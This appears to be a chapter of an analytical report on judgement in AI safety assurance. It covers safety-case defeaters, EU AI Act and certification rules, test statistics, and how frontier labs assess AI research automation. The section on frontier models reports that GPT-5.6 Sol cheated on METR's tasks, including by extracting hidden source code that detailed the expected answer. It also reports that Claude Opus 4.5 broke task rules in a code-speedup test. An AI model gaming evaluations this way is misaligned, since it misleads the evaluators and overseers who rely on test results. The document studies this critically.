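A team must refute each defeater, change the system or the argument to remove it, or accept it openly as a residual risk. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend keeping refuted defeaters in the safety case so that a later assessor who has the same doubt can check the answer. Their earlier manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), relates confidence to the number and severity of the defeaters that a team has considered and dealt with. The number alone would be a poor guide, since a developer could easily add twenty trivial doubts and refute them all.

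The aim is an argument so thorough that nobody can think of credible new information that would change the decision. This demanding standard depends on judgement, because someone has to decide which doubts are credible and when to stop looking for more. For example, a team that knows little about snow may not think of the last row in the table.

Bloomfield and Rushby regard complacency and confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, as the main hazards in assurance. Besides defeaters, they suggest having people with different backgrounds examine the argument independently, and having someone write a counter-case, which argues that the system is unsafe. Assessors should also ask how probable the evidence would be if the claim were false. In the earlier example, reviewers approved 90% of good designs and 20% of bad ones, so an approval was 4.5 times as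 likely for a good design. If a panel approves 95% of good designs and 90% of bad ones, the ratio is only 1.06, and its approval is almost no evidence that a design is good.

No one has shown that the qualitative method works better than the calculations. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) support safety cases but acknowledge that industries have adopted them because they seem sensible, without conclusive evidence that they are useful. They also mention the review of the loss of a British military Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006, which highlighted the risk that a safety case becomes a paper exercise. A list of defeaters could also become one if the developer writes both the doubts and the answers. The list does have one practical advantage over a confidence score, because an outsider can disagree with a particular entry and say why.

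### Confidence in a frontier AI safety case

Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to part of a safety case for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The argument was that a model would not create an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. One hypothetical claim was that the company could detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. This claim rested on three narrower ones about monitoring, revising the safety case and shutting the model down, and on the assumption that each step would follow the previous one without delay. A successful test of the emergency procedure supported the claim about shutdown, but the possibility that staff might not follow the procedure under real pressure was a defeater.

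The researchers then calculated how much confidence each of the fragment's seven components would need, given that all seven had to hold. For 95% confidence in the whole, each component needed about 99.3%, whether the researchers multiplied the probabilities (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95) or added the doubts (7 × 0.7% ≈ 5%). In subjective logic with a base rate of 0.5, a claim needs about 140 supporting observations and none against to reach 99.3%, and no developer could find 140 independent experts on a new type of cyberattack.

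A complete safety case has many more components, so the requirement would probably be stricter. Barrett and colleagues caution that their result applies to independent claims that must all be true. If several different lines of support back the same claim, an argument could need less confidence in each. They leave open whether any practical method can achieve the confidence that the most serious harms would require.

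Barrett and colleagues propose estimating the probabilities for individual components with a Delphi process in which language models replace the experts. Outsiders often cannot repeat a human panel's assessment or see all the reasoning behind it, but they could rerun a panel of models and read its reasons. Barrett and colleagues used the process for defeaters in the cyber case, and they recommend further investigation.

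Repeatable estimates can still be wrong, however, because copies of one model can share the same errors. The permitted doubt for each component is also only 0.7 percentage points, far less than the average error of at least 4.5 points in Lorenz and Fritz's panels of language models. Many of the questions concern future attacks, so there are no outcomes to check the answers against. Outsiders can repeat the process only while they have access to the same models.

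Rough estimates are more useful for deciding which doubts to investigate first. Barrett and colleagues consider four factors: how much a defeater would reduce confidence in the top claim, whether it would break the argument's logic, how likely it is to be right, and how much work it would take to resolve. Suppose one defeater has a 30% chance of being right, would reduce confidence by 10 percentage points and would take 20 days to investigate. Another has a 5% chance, would reduce confidence by 40 points and would take two days. If neither breaks the logic, the expected reduction is 3 points for the first and 2 for the second. Divided by the days needed to investigate, that is 0.15 points per day for the first and 1 for the second. The team should start with the second, and the order would be the same even if one of these estimates were wrong by a factor of six.

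## Certification rules that limit the assessor's discretion

Even when a safety case records every doubt, an assessor has to decide whether the remaining doubt is acceptable, and two assessors may decide differently. Laws, standards and certification schemes can settle part of that decision in advance. In the European Union they mostly specify who must check an AI system and which documents the developer must produce, and rarely how well the system has to perform.

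### European law in late 2026

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, including many that serve as safety components of products. These systems must pass a conformity assessment, a formal check that a product meets the applicable rules. Depending on the product, this check is carried out by the maker or by a notified body, an independent organisation authorised by a national authority.

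Article 15 of the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness without specifying a metric or a number. Instead, it requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) splits Articles 9 to 15 into 87 separate requirements, which four raters classified. Only 27 dealt with a source of risk specific to AI, such as unrepresentative data. Another 40 required a process and 20 required documents. All 18 requirements in Article 9, on risk management, were about process, so the provider has to work out which risks its system poses. None of the 27 explicitly covers data drift, one of the concerns that the train project left open.

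The classification itself took judgement. The four raters reached a kappa of 0.61 on whether a requirement addressed an AI-specific risk, and one pair reached only 0.46, although all four worked at the same institution.

Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request, and a product that follows one is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The Commission's request covers accuracy and robustness, among other subjects, but Wolny, Vock and colleagues (2025) point out in *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications* that it does not state how detailed the standards must be. In October 2026 the Commission announced a harmonised standard for quality management in high-risk AI, EN 18286:2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera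 norma armonizada*. It covers how a company organises its work, so assessors cannot use it to determine what score a detector needs.

Any committee that sets a threshold in a standard also decides how much risk the public will bear. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports a request in November that the Commission make the development of EU AI standards more open.

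Lawmakers have postponed the high-risk duties to leave time for the standards. The current dates are:

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act: high-risk uses, such as employment and critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act: safety components of products | 2 August 2028 |

The two AI Act dates come from an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. The Commission had proposed linking the duties to the readiness of the standards, but A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the final law uses fixed delays. If the standards are late again, assessors will have to interpret "appropriate" without them.

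Article 15 will not apply directly to a driverless train, even in 2028. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* explains that the AI Act applies in full to products such as toys and medical devices, but relies on each industry's legislation to adopt AI requirements for cars, aircraft and rail systems. The Omnibus moved machinery into the second group. A machine maker should therefore not need a separate assessment under the AI Act, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*.

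The Machinery Regulation requires a notified body to assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation*, note that neither the regulation nor the AI Act defines the term. Wolny and colleagues read it as covering only systems that keep learning in use. On that reading, a network that detects people near a circular saw and never changes after training falls outside the category, though it can miss a person just as easily as one that keeps learning. It might still need outside assessment as a device that detects people, if no harmonised standard covers it.

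Wolny and colleagues also expected that such a standard would take the system out of the AI Act's high-risk class. The Commission rejected this view in its draft guidelines of May 2026, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*. Specialists can therefore disagree about which rules apply before anyone has assessed the product.

### Technical standards

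The technical standards leave similar gaps. ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles, makes a safety case the developer's main deliverable and describes properties that the argument can use, but it does not specify the safety requirements for a particular system. EN 50716, the European standard for railway software, covers AI only in general terms.

Wolny and colleagues doubt that following such guidance guarantees a strong argument or acceptance by a notified body. Researchers have proposed several structures for the argument but have not agreed on when to use each. One criticism of the AMLAS method is that an assessor cannot settle its claims one at a time. The claim that a system is sufficiently safe breaks down into claims that the training data are sufficiently good and the model sufficiently correct, but how good the data must be depends on how correct the model is.

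Fresz, Brajovic and Huber, in *AI Certification*, summarise two German studies in which companies often asked for clearly defined performance thresholds. The researchers nevertheless expect certification to rely mainly on examining how developers built a system. For now, certifiers can rely on established rules for the hardware, the conventional software and the company's procedures, but they have to judge a learned component's performance case by case.

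### A pass mark with no failures allowed

A fixed test with a fixed pass mark is the simplest way to limit discretion. Suppose a rule requires evidence, at 95% confidence, that a system fails in fewer than 1% of cases, and allows no failures during the test. If the true failure rate were exactly 1%, the chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure would be 0.99ⁿ. The test must be long enough to bring this chance down to 5%:

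n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

The system therefore has to pass 299 trials, rounded earlier to "about 300" for the train's 1% objective. A system with a higher failure rate would be even less likely to pass.

The assessor no longer has to decide whether the performance is good enough. However, the calculation holds only if the trials are independent and representative, and someone has to judge both. Successive video frames of one obstacle, for example, are not independent trials. A representative sample may also include too few trials in rare conditions. If 5% of journeys take place in fog, a representative sample of 299 includes about 15 in fog, and 15 successes show only that the failure rate in fog is below about 18%. To show a failure rate below 1% in each of six conditions, a team would need 6 × 299 = 1,794 trials.

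The rule also rejects many systems that meet the requirement:

| True failure rate | Chance of passing 299 trials |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 0.1% | 74% |
| 0.01% | 97% |

A developer whose system fails will want to try again, perhaps with good reason. But if the rule allows ten attempts, each with new trials, a system with a 1% failure rate has about a 40% chance of passing at least once. The rule should therefore limit the number of attempts in advance. It could also allow a few failures in a longer test. Allowing one failure raises the required number of trials to 473, and allowing two raises it to 628.

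### Choosing the acceptable risk in public

Setting a pass mark, such as a 1% failure rate, means deciding how much danger is tolerable. In *Bounding the Black Box* (April 2026), Levy and Perl propose giving that decision to a public authority instead of developers and testers. The authority first fixes the highest acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of disturbances, ε, within which the system must keep working. A tester then calculates an upper bound on the system's failure rate, and the system gets a certificate only if this bound is no higher than δ.

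Levy and Perl compare δ to a speed limit, through which society accepts some accidents in return for mobility. The authority has to publish the value and the reasons for it, so that the people who bear the risk can object. As with the track detector's thresholds, the authority chooses the value before the test. According to Levy and Perl, no major jurisdiction has yet taken this step for AI.

For the second stage they use two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA, which Levy helped to develop. The test works as follows:

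1. The tester draws images of one category, such as pedestrians, and keeps those that the network classifies correctly.
2. Software makes many randomly disturbed copies of each image, within the limits of ε.
3. For each copy, it records the highest confidence that the network gives to any wrong answer.
4. It checks whether these values follow a normal distribution, if necessary after a mathematical transformation. If they do, it uses the fitted curve to estimate how often a disturbance would make the network choose a wrong answer.
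5. It averages the estimates over all the images and adds a margin for sampling error.

An outside body can repeat the test without access to the network's internal parameters, so the certificate is easier to challenge than a file of process documents.

However, the first step is a serious weakness. The tester keeps only correctly classified images, so the result leaves out every pedestrian the network misses before the images are disturbed. A detector that misses five pedestrians in 100 and never changes its answer about the other 95 would get a perfect score. A regulator would need a separate limit on misses in undisturbed images.

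Levy and Perl demonstrate the scheme on a car's automatic emergency brake. They take their δ from aviation, one failure in a billion hours, and divide it among three disturbances: glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise. The condition is

Σ ωᵢ · P(failure | εᵢ) ≤ δ,

where ωᵢ is how often the car meets disturbance i. A rare disturbance can thus have a higher failure probability than a common one. They call the case a proof of concept and report no tested images, failure rates or certificate for it.

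A real test would be hard to carry out at that level. The margin in the fifth step comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which for a margin t and a permitted error probability α requires about

n = ln(1/α) / (2t²)

samples. Even if the estimated failure rate is zero, t can be no larger than δ. The table compares the result with simple pass-or-fail trials in which no failure occurs:

| δ | Confidence | Pass-or-fail trials | Samples under Hoeffding's inequality |
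|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 299 | about 15,000 |
| One in a billion | 99% | 4.6 billion | 2.3 billion billion |

At a million images per second, the last figure would take about 73,000 years. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is very conservative and could lead developers to abandon systems that are safe enough. The authority sets δ per hour, but the test produces a probability per disturbed image. A camera that takes ten images a second takes 36,000 an hour, so someone must decide how many consecutive misses count as a brake failure.

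The assumption in the fourth step also matters more as δ gets smaller. On small networks of about 300 neurons, RoMA's estimates came within 1% of the exact values and took less than 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. When language models were tested on input with typing errors, the values often did not follow a normal distribution, yet one estimate of robustness was 94.44% against a true value of 94.61%. This accuracy is useful when failure rates are several per cent, but an error of 0.17 percentage points is more than a million times larger than a failure rate of one in a billion.

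If the values are not normally distributed, Levy and Perl suggest narrowing ε until they are, or checking every possible input in a small domain. Narrowing ε could defeat the purpose of the first stage, because the authority should choose ε to match the conditions of use, not to make a statistical method work. The authority ought to approve any change to ε.

Under the scheme, the authority rather than the assessor chooses the acceptable risk and the disturbances. Assessors or other experts still have to estimate how often each disturbance occurs and check that the images are representative. Levy and Perl exclude explainability, fairness, deliberate attacks and inputs outside the stated domain, so an assessor would judge those as before. The order of the two stages is the most useful part of the proposal, and an authority could adopt that order with a simpler test, such as the one with 299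 trials.

### Audit catalogues

An audit catalogue lists the criteria that an auditor checks, so two auditors are less likely to examine different things. The Austrian testing company TÜV AUSTRIA has been developing one with researchers in Linz since 2019 and has used it to audit several AI systems in production. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes the catalogue's core idea, "functional trustworthiness", which combines a precise statistical definition of the application domain, minimum performance requirements based on risk, and a statistical test on independent samples from that domain.

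The first part is stricter than it may sound. An operational design domain can simply list conditions such as fog and darkness, but a tester who wants a representative sample also has to know how often each occurs. The white paper's formula for the risk of a model f shows why:

R(f) = ∫∫ L(f(x), y) · p(x, y) dy dx.

Here x is an input, y is the correct answer, L is the loss from the model's error and p describes how often each combination occurs. Suppose a detector misses 0.5% of obstacles in clear weather and 5% in fog, and every miss has the same loss. The overall miss rate would be 0.73% on a railway line where fog accounts for 5% of encounters and 1.4% on a line where it accounts for 20%, so the detector would meet a 1% limit only on the first line.

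Schweighofer and colleagues name four common pitfalls from their audits: data leakage, inadequate definitions of the domain, neglect of biases and a lack of controls for drift. Data leakage means information from the test data has reached the training process. For example, a developer might split a video at random into training and test images. Nearly every test image would then have an almost identical neighbour in the training set, and the score would be much too high. An auditor who only compares the score with the threshold would not notice. Requiring independently sampled test data prevents this error, provided the auditor checks where the samples came from.

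The catalogue leaves an auditor less freedom to accept a developer's own choice of test, but it makes the definition of the domain decisive. Whoever writes that definition needs to know the railway as well as statistics. Auditors also assess the development team's competence, data collection and monitoring plans, which all require judgement even though the catalogue lists them.

German practitioners treat a catalogue by the research organisation Fraunhofer as a de facto standard, but Fresz and colleagues report that its length, roughly 160 pages, makes it difficult to use. They also report that it is designed for the final assessment and gives little help during development. A developer who first applies it at the end may discover only after collecting all the data that the domain definition is faulty.

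### The Swiss certification scheme

Researchers at the Zurich University of Applied Sciences and the Swiss certification company CertX developed a certification scheme that links each objective to ways of meeting it. They derived the objectives from 38 laws, standards and guidelines. Weng's *Trusting Artificial Intelligence in Safety Critical Systems* presented an early version with 73 objectives for transparency and reliability, 256 "means of compliance", 55 qualitative and quantitative criteria, and 95 technical methods.

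One objective requires the applicant to define metrics for performance and reliability. The applicant must choose a "suitable" set of metrics, justify that choice comprehensively, and state the expected performance on the training, validation and test data. An assessor can quickly see if any of these is missing, but must still judge whether the metrics are suitable and the justification is good enough. The same was true of the model design requirement rewritten in an earlier section.

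The scheme also lets the applicant rate the system's risk as minimal, limited or high, and this rating determines how strict the assessment will be. According to *AI Assessment in Practice* by Forster, Schilling and colleagues, the certifier then checks the rating against the definitions in the AI Act. The check matters because the applicant has an interest in a low rating.

Forster and colleagues report tests on two real computer-vision uses, the classification of skin lesions and the detection of vehicles on construction sites. Little is public about how the scheme performed in industry. Denzel, Brunner and colleagues, in *Towards the Certification of AI-based Systems*, keep their industrial partners' cases confidential and publish a separate example instead. They trained a network on a public collection of 25,331 images of skin lesions, then added noise and changed the brightness. These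 are some of the results:

| Disturbance | Mean accuracy, with 95% interval | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate noise | 0.713 ± 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Strong noise | 0.697 ± 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Moderate noise and brightness change | 0.691 ± 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Strong noise and brightness change | 0.675 ± 0.35 | 0.21 |

The calibration error is the average gap between the network's confidence and its accuracy. It doubled between the first row and the last, while mean accuracy fell by less than four percentage points. An assessor who looked only at accuracy would have missed most of the deterioration.

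Denzel and colleagues do not reach a verdict in this example because they do not set a required accuracy. The last interval also extends above 1, which is impossible for an accuracy, so an assessor should question how they calculated it. Accuracy is also a doubtful metric here because it counts a missed melanoma the same as a harmless mole mistaken for one, although missing a melanoma can be fatal. The applicant could meet the objective of defining a metric even if that metric is unsuitable.

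The example uses SHAP, a feature attribution method, for transparency. In slides, Weng presents explanations from two versions of SHAP and asks which one a physician would trust. The scheme can require the applicant to supply an explanation and defend the choice of method, but a person still has to decide which explanation a physician would trust.

Denzel and colleagues call the scarcity of suitable metrics for real-world conditions concerning. Forster and colleagues say that human oversight lacks established methods and metrics, and that fairness, which they have yet to add, has no universally accepted metrics. They report that a later version has 62 objectives for human oversight and only two for safety. The number of objectives is therefore a poor guide to how much protection a certificate offers.

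The scheme makes it much harder for an assessor to overlook a topic. The applicant first chooses the metrics and methods, and the assessor then decides whether those choices were right. This division is reasonable because the applicant knows the system best, but it works only if the assessor knows enough to challenge the applicant's choices.

### Rules about assessors

Every scheme leaves some room for judgement, so rules can also govern the people who exercise it. A national authority must already assess an organisation's competence before that organisation can act as a notified body. Locherer and colleagues cite a warning that there may be too few such bodies for AI safety systems. Stricter competence rules would worsen any shortage at first, but lax rules would admit assessors who cannot recognise a bad design.

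The legal route also affects what an assessor examines. Under the Machinery Regulation, the notified body can examine a sample of the product, the manufacturer's quality management system or each individual unit, depending on the route. An expert in neural networks may be essential for examining a sample or individual units, but is less obviously essential for assessing the quality management system, where the body mainly reviews how the manufacturer works. A rule that demands "competent" assessors should therefore specify which skills they need.

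Assessors have difficulty staying independent when manufacturers choose and pay them. An assessor that refuses many products may lose customers to one that refuses few. An authority could assign assessors itself, or require manufacturers to disclose earlier refusals when they apply to another assessor. Either rule would remove some of the pressure to approve, but would not make an assessor more likely to notice a fault.

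Written reasons let others check a decision. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires notified bodies to give detailed reasons when they refuse a certificate, and requires that their decisions be open to appeal. Appeals protect developers from mistakes, but they can also weaken safety, because developers will appeal against refusals but have no reason to appeal against approvals.

Suppose an assessor wrongly refuses 10% of good designs and wrongly approves 20% of bad ones, and that different assessors make their mistakes independently. Four possible rules then have these effects:

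| Rule | Good designs refused | Bad designs approved |
|---|---|---|
| One assessor decides | 10% | 20% |
| A second assessor rehears every refusal and has the final word | 1% | 36% |
| Every approval needs a second assessor's agreement | 19% | 4% |
| Three assessors decide by majority | 2.8% | 10.4% |

The second rule gives bad designs two chances to pass, which nearly doubles the share of them approved. An appeal body can reduce this effect by overturning a refusal only when it finds a specific error in the written reasons, instead of judging the whole design again. The authority could also let other parties, such as a railway's staff, challenge an approval.

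Second opinions on approvals, by contrast, guard against wrong approvals and suit functions where such an error could kill people. They double the demand for scarce assessors, and they help less when both assessors have the same blind spots. A regulator could reserve them for the most dangerous functions and for cases where the first assessor had to rely heavily on judgement. All these rules affect who decides and how easily others can correct the decision, but they do not define a safe design.

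### The case for discretion

The best argument for strict rules comes from aviation. Levy and Perl say that no commercial aircraft crash on record resulted from a failure in software certified under aviation's software standard, DO-178. But this record does not count crashes in which the software largely did what its requirements specified and the requirements were unsafe. This happened in two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, when flight-control software repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. Learned components are more exposed to this problem because nobody can write complete requirements for them.

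Developers can also prepare for a fixed test. If a rule lists fog, glare and noise, a team can train its detector on those disturbances and pass, even if the detector still fails when wet leaves cover the track. An assessor free to go beyond the list could ask about the leaves. Levy and Perl acknowledge that a badly chosen ε could result in a system being certified for meeting a flawed metric rather than for operating safely. Locherer and colleagues also think that ticking off long lists of requirements is not enough, and want developers to present an argument that assessors can examine claim by claim.

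Rules also go out of date. Schnitzer and colleagues argue in their study of the AI Act that legislators delegate the details to standards bodies because they cannot usefully write a constantly changing state of the art into law. Detailed schemes change quickly too. The Swiss scheme cut its means of compliance for transparency from 100 to 53 between its two published versions, while keeping the same 29 objectives, and Forster and colleagues expect to need new requirements for large language models. A threshold can also become too lenient as technology improves. If most detectors on the market come to miss only one obstacle in 1,000, a 1% limit would still admit one that misses ten times as many.

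Discretion makes results harder to predict, and an assessor under commercial pressure can use it to approve a weak system. An authority can limit that danger by letting assessors be stricter than the rules but not more lenient. It would set a minimum test that no assessor may waive, and let an assessor refuse or restrict a system that passes, with written reasons and a right of appeal. For example, a train could pass 299 trials and still get permission to run only in dry weather, because none of the trials took place in snow. If the authority publishes these reasons, other developers can test for snow before they apply, and the authority can turn reasons that recur into requirements.

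## Judging frontier models when tests do not decide

Companies that develop frontier models largely decide for themselves whether a new model is safe enough to release. The leading companies publish safety frameworks, which name dangerous capabilities and set a threshold for each. A model that crosses a threshold needs stronger safeguards. The framework serves as the safety requirement, but the same company writes it, tests the model against it and decides whether the model meets it.

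Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, have each set a threshold for automating AI research. A model that could do this work might speed up the development of more capable models, leaving people less time to deal with the risks. No agreed metric exists for this capability, and the tests companies once used to rule it out become less useful as models improve.

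### One model, three time horizons

The 50% time horizon expresses a model's ability in terms of human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines it as the time people typically take for tasks that the model completes half the time. Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, run the model on the same tasks and fit a curve of the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

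where p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, p is one half.

The research organisation METR (2026), which developed the measure, tried to apply it to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software, and the result depended on how it scored those attempts:

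| Cheating attempts count as | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (METR discards them) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of 40-hour weeks.

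An invented example shows how scoring can have such a large effect. A model makes 100 attempts at tasks that take a person 4 hours. It solves 70 honestly, cheats on 10 and fails 20. On 100 attempts at 16-hour tasks, it solves 40, cheats on 30 and fails 30. Fitting the curve to these results gives:

| Cheating attempts count as | Success at 4 hours | Success at 16 hours | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
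| Failures | 70% | 40% | 10 hours |
| Nothing | 78% | 57% | 24 hours |
| Successes | 80% | 70% | 141 hours |

The model cheats more on longer tasks, so counting attempts that involved cheating as successes makes the curve of success rate against task length much flatter. The curve then falls to 50% at a task length far beyond the longest task in the test, where there are no data to check it.

If testers count cheating as failure, they may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly. If they count it as success, they credit the model with work it did not do. If they discard the attempts, they assume that the remaining ones are typical, and for GPT-5.6 Sol this left no data for several informative long tasks. Testers could fix the bugs and run the tasks again, but METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions also affect how often a model cheats.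 The metric therefore has a construct validity problem that more attempts at the same tasks would not solve.

METR still gave a verdict. It did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol would enable fully automated AI research or that it met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR based this on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. This is reasonable, but trends are least reliable when a model improves suddenly, which is also when a warning would be most useful.

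### Claude Opus 4.5: tests and a staff survey

Anthropic publishes a system card with each major model, describing the tests it ran and what it concluded. In the card for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, Anthropic applied a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model crosses if it can "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic".

The company had planned to settle the matter with rule-out tests. A low score in such a test is evidence that the model lacks the capability, while a high score leaves the question open. These are some of the results:

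| Test | Result | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 45 software problems that take an engineer over an hour | 21 solved | More than half |
| Research tasks similar to the company's own work | 0.604 | 0.6 |
| Speeding up a piece of low-level code | 252 times faster (best attempt) | 100 times |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 16.5 times faster | 4 times |
| Writing a compiler for an unfamiliar language | 69% of the complex test cases | 90% |

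Anthropic concluded that its main set of tests was saturated or nearly saturated and could no longer rule the capability out. It also acknowledged that the line between weak and strong performance on the research tasks was subjective. It had dropped two variants of the low-level code test because the testing software repeatedly prompted the model to look for further improvements, which often led it to break the rules of the task. The automatic grader accepted solutions that broke the rules, so the scores reflected both skill and a willingness to break them.

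Anthropic therefore relied partly on a survey of 18 technical staff, recruited mainly from the 30 heaviest users of its programming tool, Claude Code. Each spent more than two hours testing the model on their own research tasks, took notes and estimated how much it raised their productivity. Anthropic also asked them whether the model could completely automate a junior machine learning researcher. It would treat the threshold as ruled out if fewer than half said yes and the median estimated productivity gain was below a factor of three.

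None of the 18 thought the model had crossed the threshold, though two described it as a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, with significant caveats. The median estimate was a 100% improvement, or a factor of two, and the mean was 220%, or a factor of 3.2. The model would have failed the second condition if Anthropic had used the mean. Using the median is defensible, because a few very high estimates can distort the mean in such a small group. But the first condition was lenient, since eight of the 18 could have said yes without changing the result.

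It is also unclear how far the participants were judging the model rather than the software around it. Most would rather have lost access to the new model than to Claude Code, so the software provided much of the benefit. Anthropic thought it plausible that models with highly effective software of this kind were not very far from the threshold.

Under a set procedure, one internal team tested the model and wrote a report, a second internal team criticised the report, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive made the decision. The company also consulted outside experts on the results. It expected to depend more on expert judgement in future, because models would soon solve any short, well-defined task that a human expert could.

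In comments that wunan quoted on the forum LessWrong, Hjalmar Wijk, one of the researchers behind the time horizon, wrote that Anthropic had provided very little evidence to rule out an imminent and dramatic acceleration of AI research. He suspected that the staff had overestimated their productivity gains. If so, the survey was an unreliable measure, although this error would make the model look more capable than it was.

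### Claude Opus 4.6: sixteen answers and a follow-up

For its next major model, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR examined the survey in detail in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The survey's most important question was whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher (grade L4 at Anthropic) within three months, with modest improvements to the surrounding tools.

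The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". A person who put the chance at 1% and another who put it at 49% would both have chosen it. Even if everyone had chosen it, the risk could still have been one that few safety engineers would accept. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people enter any percentage.

Five of the 16 first chose a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question as intended, so METR considered it more accurate to say that 15 participants put the chance below 50% after the follow-up.

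Checking only one kind of answer can bias a survey even if nobody pressures the participants. Suppose eight of 16 people think the threshold is within reach, and a quarter of each side misreads the question and gives the wrong answer. The first count is still eight "yes" to eight "no", because two people have made a mistake in each direction. If the company follows up only with those who answered "yes", it corrects two mistakes and the count becomes six "yes" to ten "no", because the two people who answered "no" by mistake are never asked again. METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

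The survey's wording could also have influenced the answers. Staff read at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling the threshold in or out, and the table with the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work, because of its own randomised trials on programmers.

METR rated the risk report's main claims on whether the analysis was rigorous, whether the information was adequate and whether METR agreed. It found "significant issues" with the rigour of the central argument, but agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It based its agreement largely on outside evidence, including its own evaluations and the lack of credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field of research during months of public use.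 Without that evidence, it would probably have rated some issues "critical", its most severe grade.

Evidence from months of public use is available only after the model is released, so a reviewer who had to decide beforehand whether to approve the release would have had to rely much more on the survey.

### From replacing a researcher to doubling the pace

METR also objected to the threshold itself. Progress could speed up enormously without any model fully replacing a researcher, for example if AI systems wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed all the results while people still chose the direction of research. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 was not close to full automation, but was uncertain whether this was enough to consider the risk low.

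By September 2026, Anthropic was also reporting on the pace of research. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 concludes that the model remains far from replacing the company's research scientists and engineers, and that internal measures show no sustained doubling in the pace of development attributable to AI.

A twofold acceleration sounds more measurable than the replacement of a researcher, but it is easy to confuse with a twofold gain in productivity. The median participant in the Opus 4.5 survey had already reported a gain of that size ten months earlier. Research also includes steps that a faster programmer does not shorten, such as waiting for a model to train. If AI makes a share s of the work k times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speed-up is

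1 / (1 − s + s/k).

If programming takes up 40% of a project and AI makes it four times as fast, the whole project is only about 1.4 times as fast (1/0.7). Even if programming took no time, the speed-up would be below 1.7. Someone at the company has to estimate programming's share of the project, which may change as staff reorganise their work around the new tools.

Deciding what counts as "attributable" and "sustained" also takes judgement. If a company's models improve twice as fast as the year before, part of the cause may be more staff or computing power. To isolate the effect of AI, an analyst has to estimate how fast the company would have progressed without it, which nobody can observe. Someone must also decide how many months count as sustained. A longer period gives a more reliable result but a later warning.

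Another Anthropic measure, the R&D Automation Index, tracks the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put this share at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. It noted that its own models had made the ratings.

The index is useful because it can show a trend long before full automation. But it measures who leads the work, and a project led by Claude could take longer than one led by a person. The ratings are also open to the shared errors described earlier for panels of language models. If a newer model took over the rating, part of any rise in the index could come from the change of rater. An assessor could check for this by having the older model rate a sample of recent work, and by asking people who do not know the model's ratings to rate the same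 sample.

Some release decisions rely on comparison with an earlier model. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, Anthropic judged the model no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already assessed. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts this kind of argument, provided someone has confirmed that a lower price and higher speed do not change the conclusion. But he complains that the autonomy tests are fully saturated and that Anthropic is "going on vibes", and he sees no sign of a remedy.

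Comparisons also become less reliable as they accumulate. Anthropic rated Opus 5.5's research capabilities as equal to or slightly above those of another earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1. If each of five successive models were 10% more capable than the one before, the last would be about 61% more capable than the original model. A company that relies on comparisons therefore has to reassess a model from scratch occasionally, which requires the kind of test that is now hard to find.

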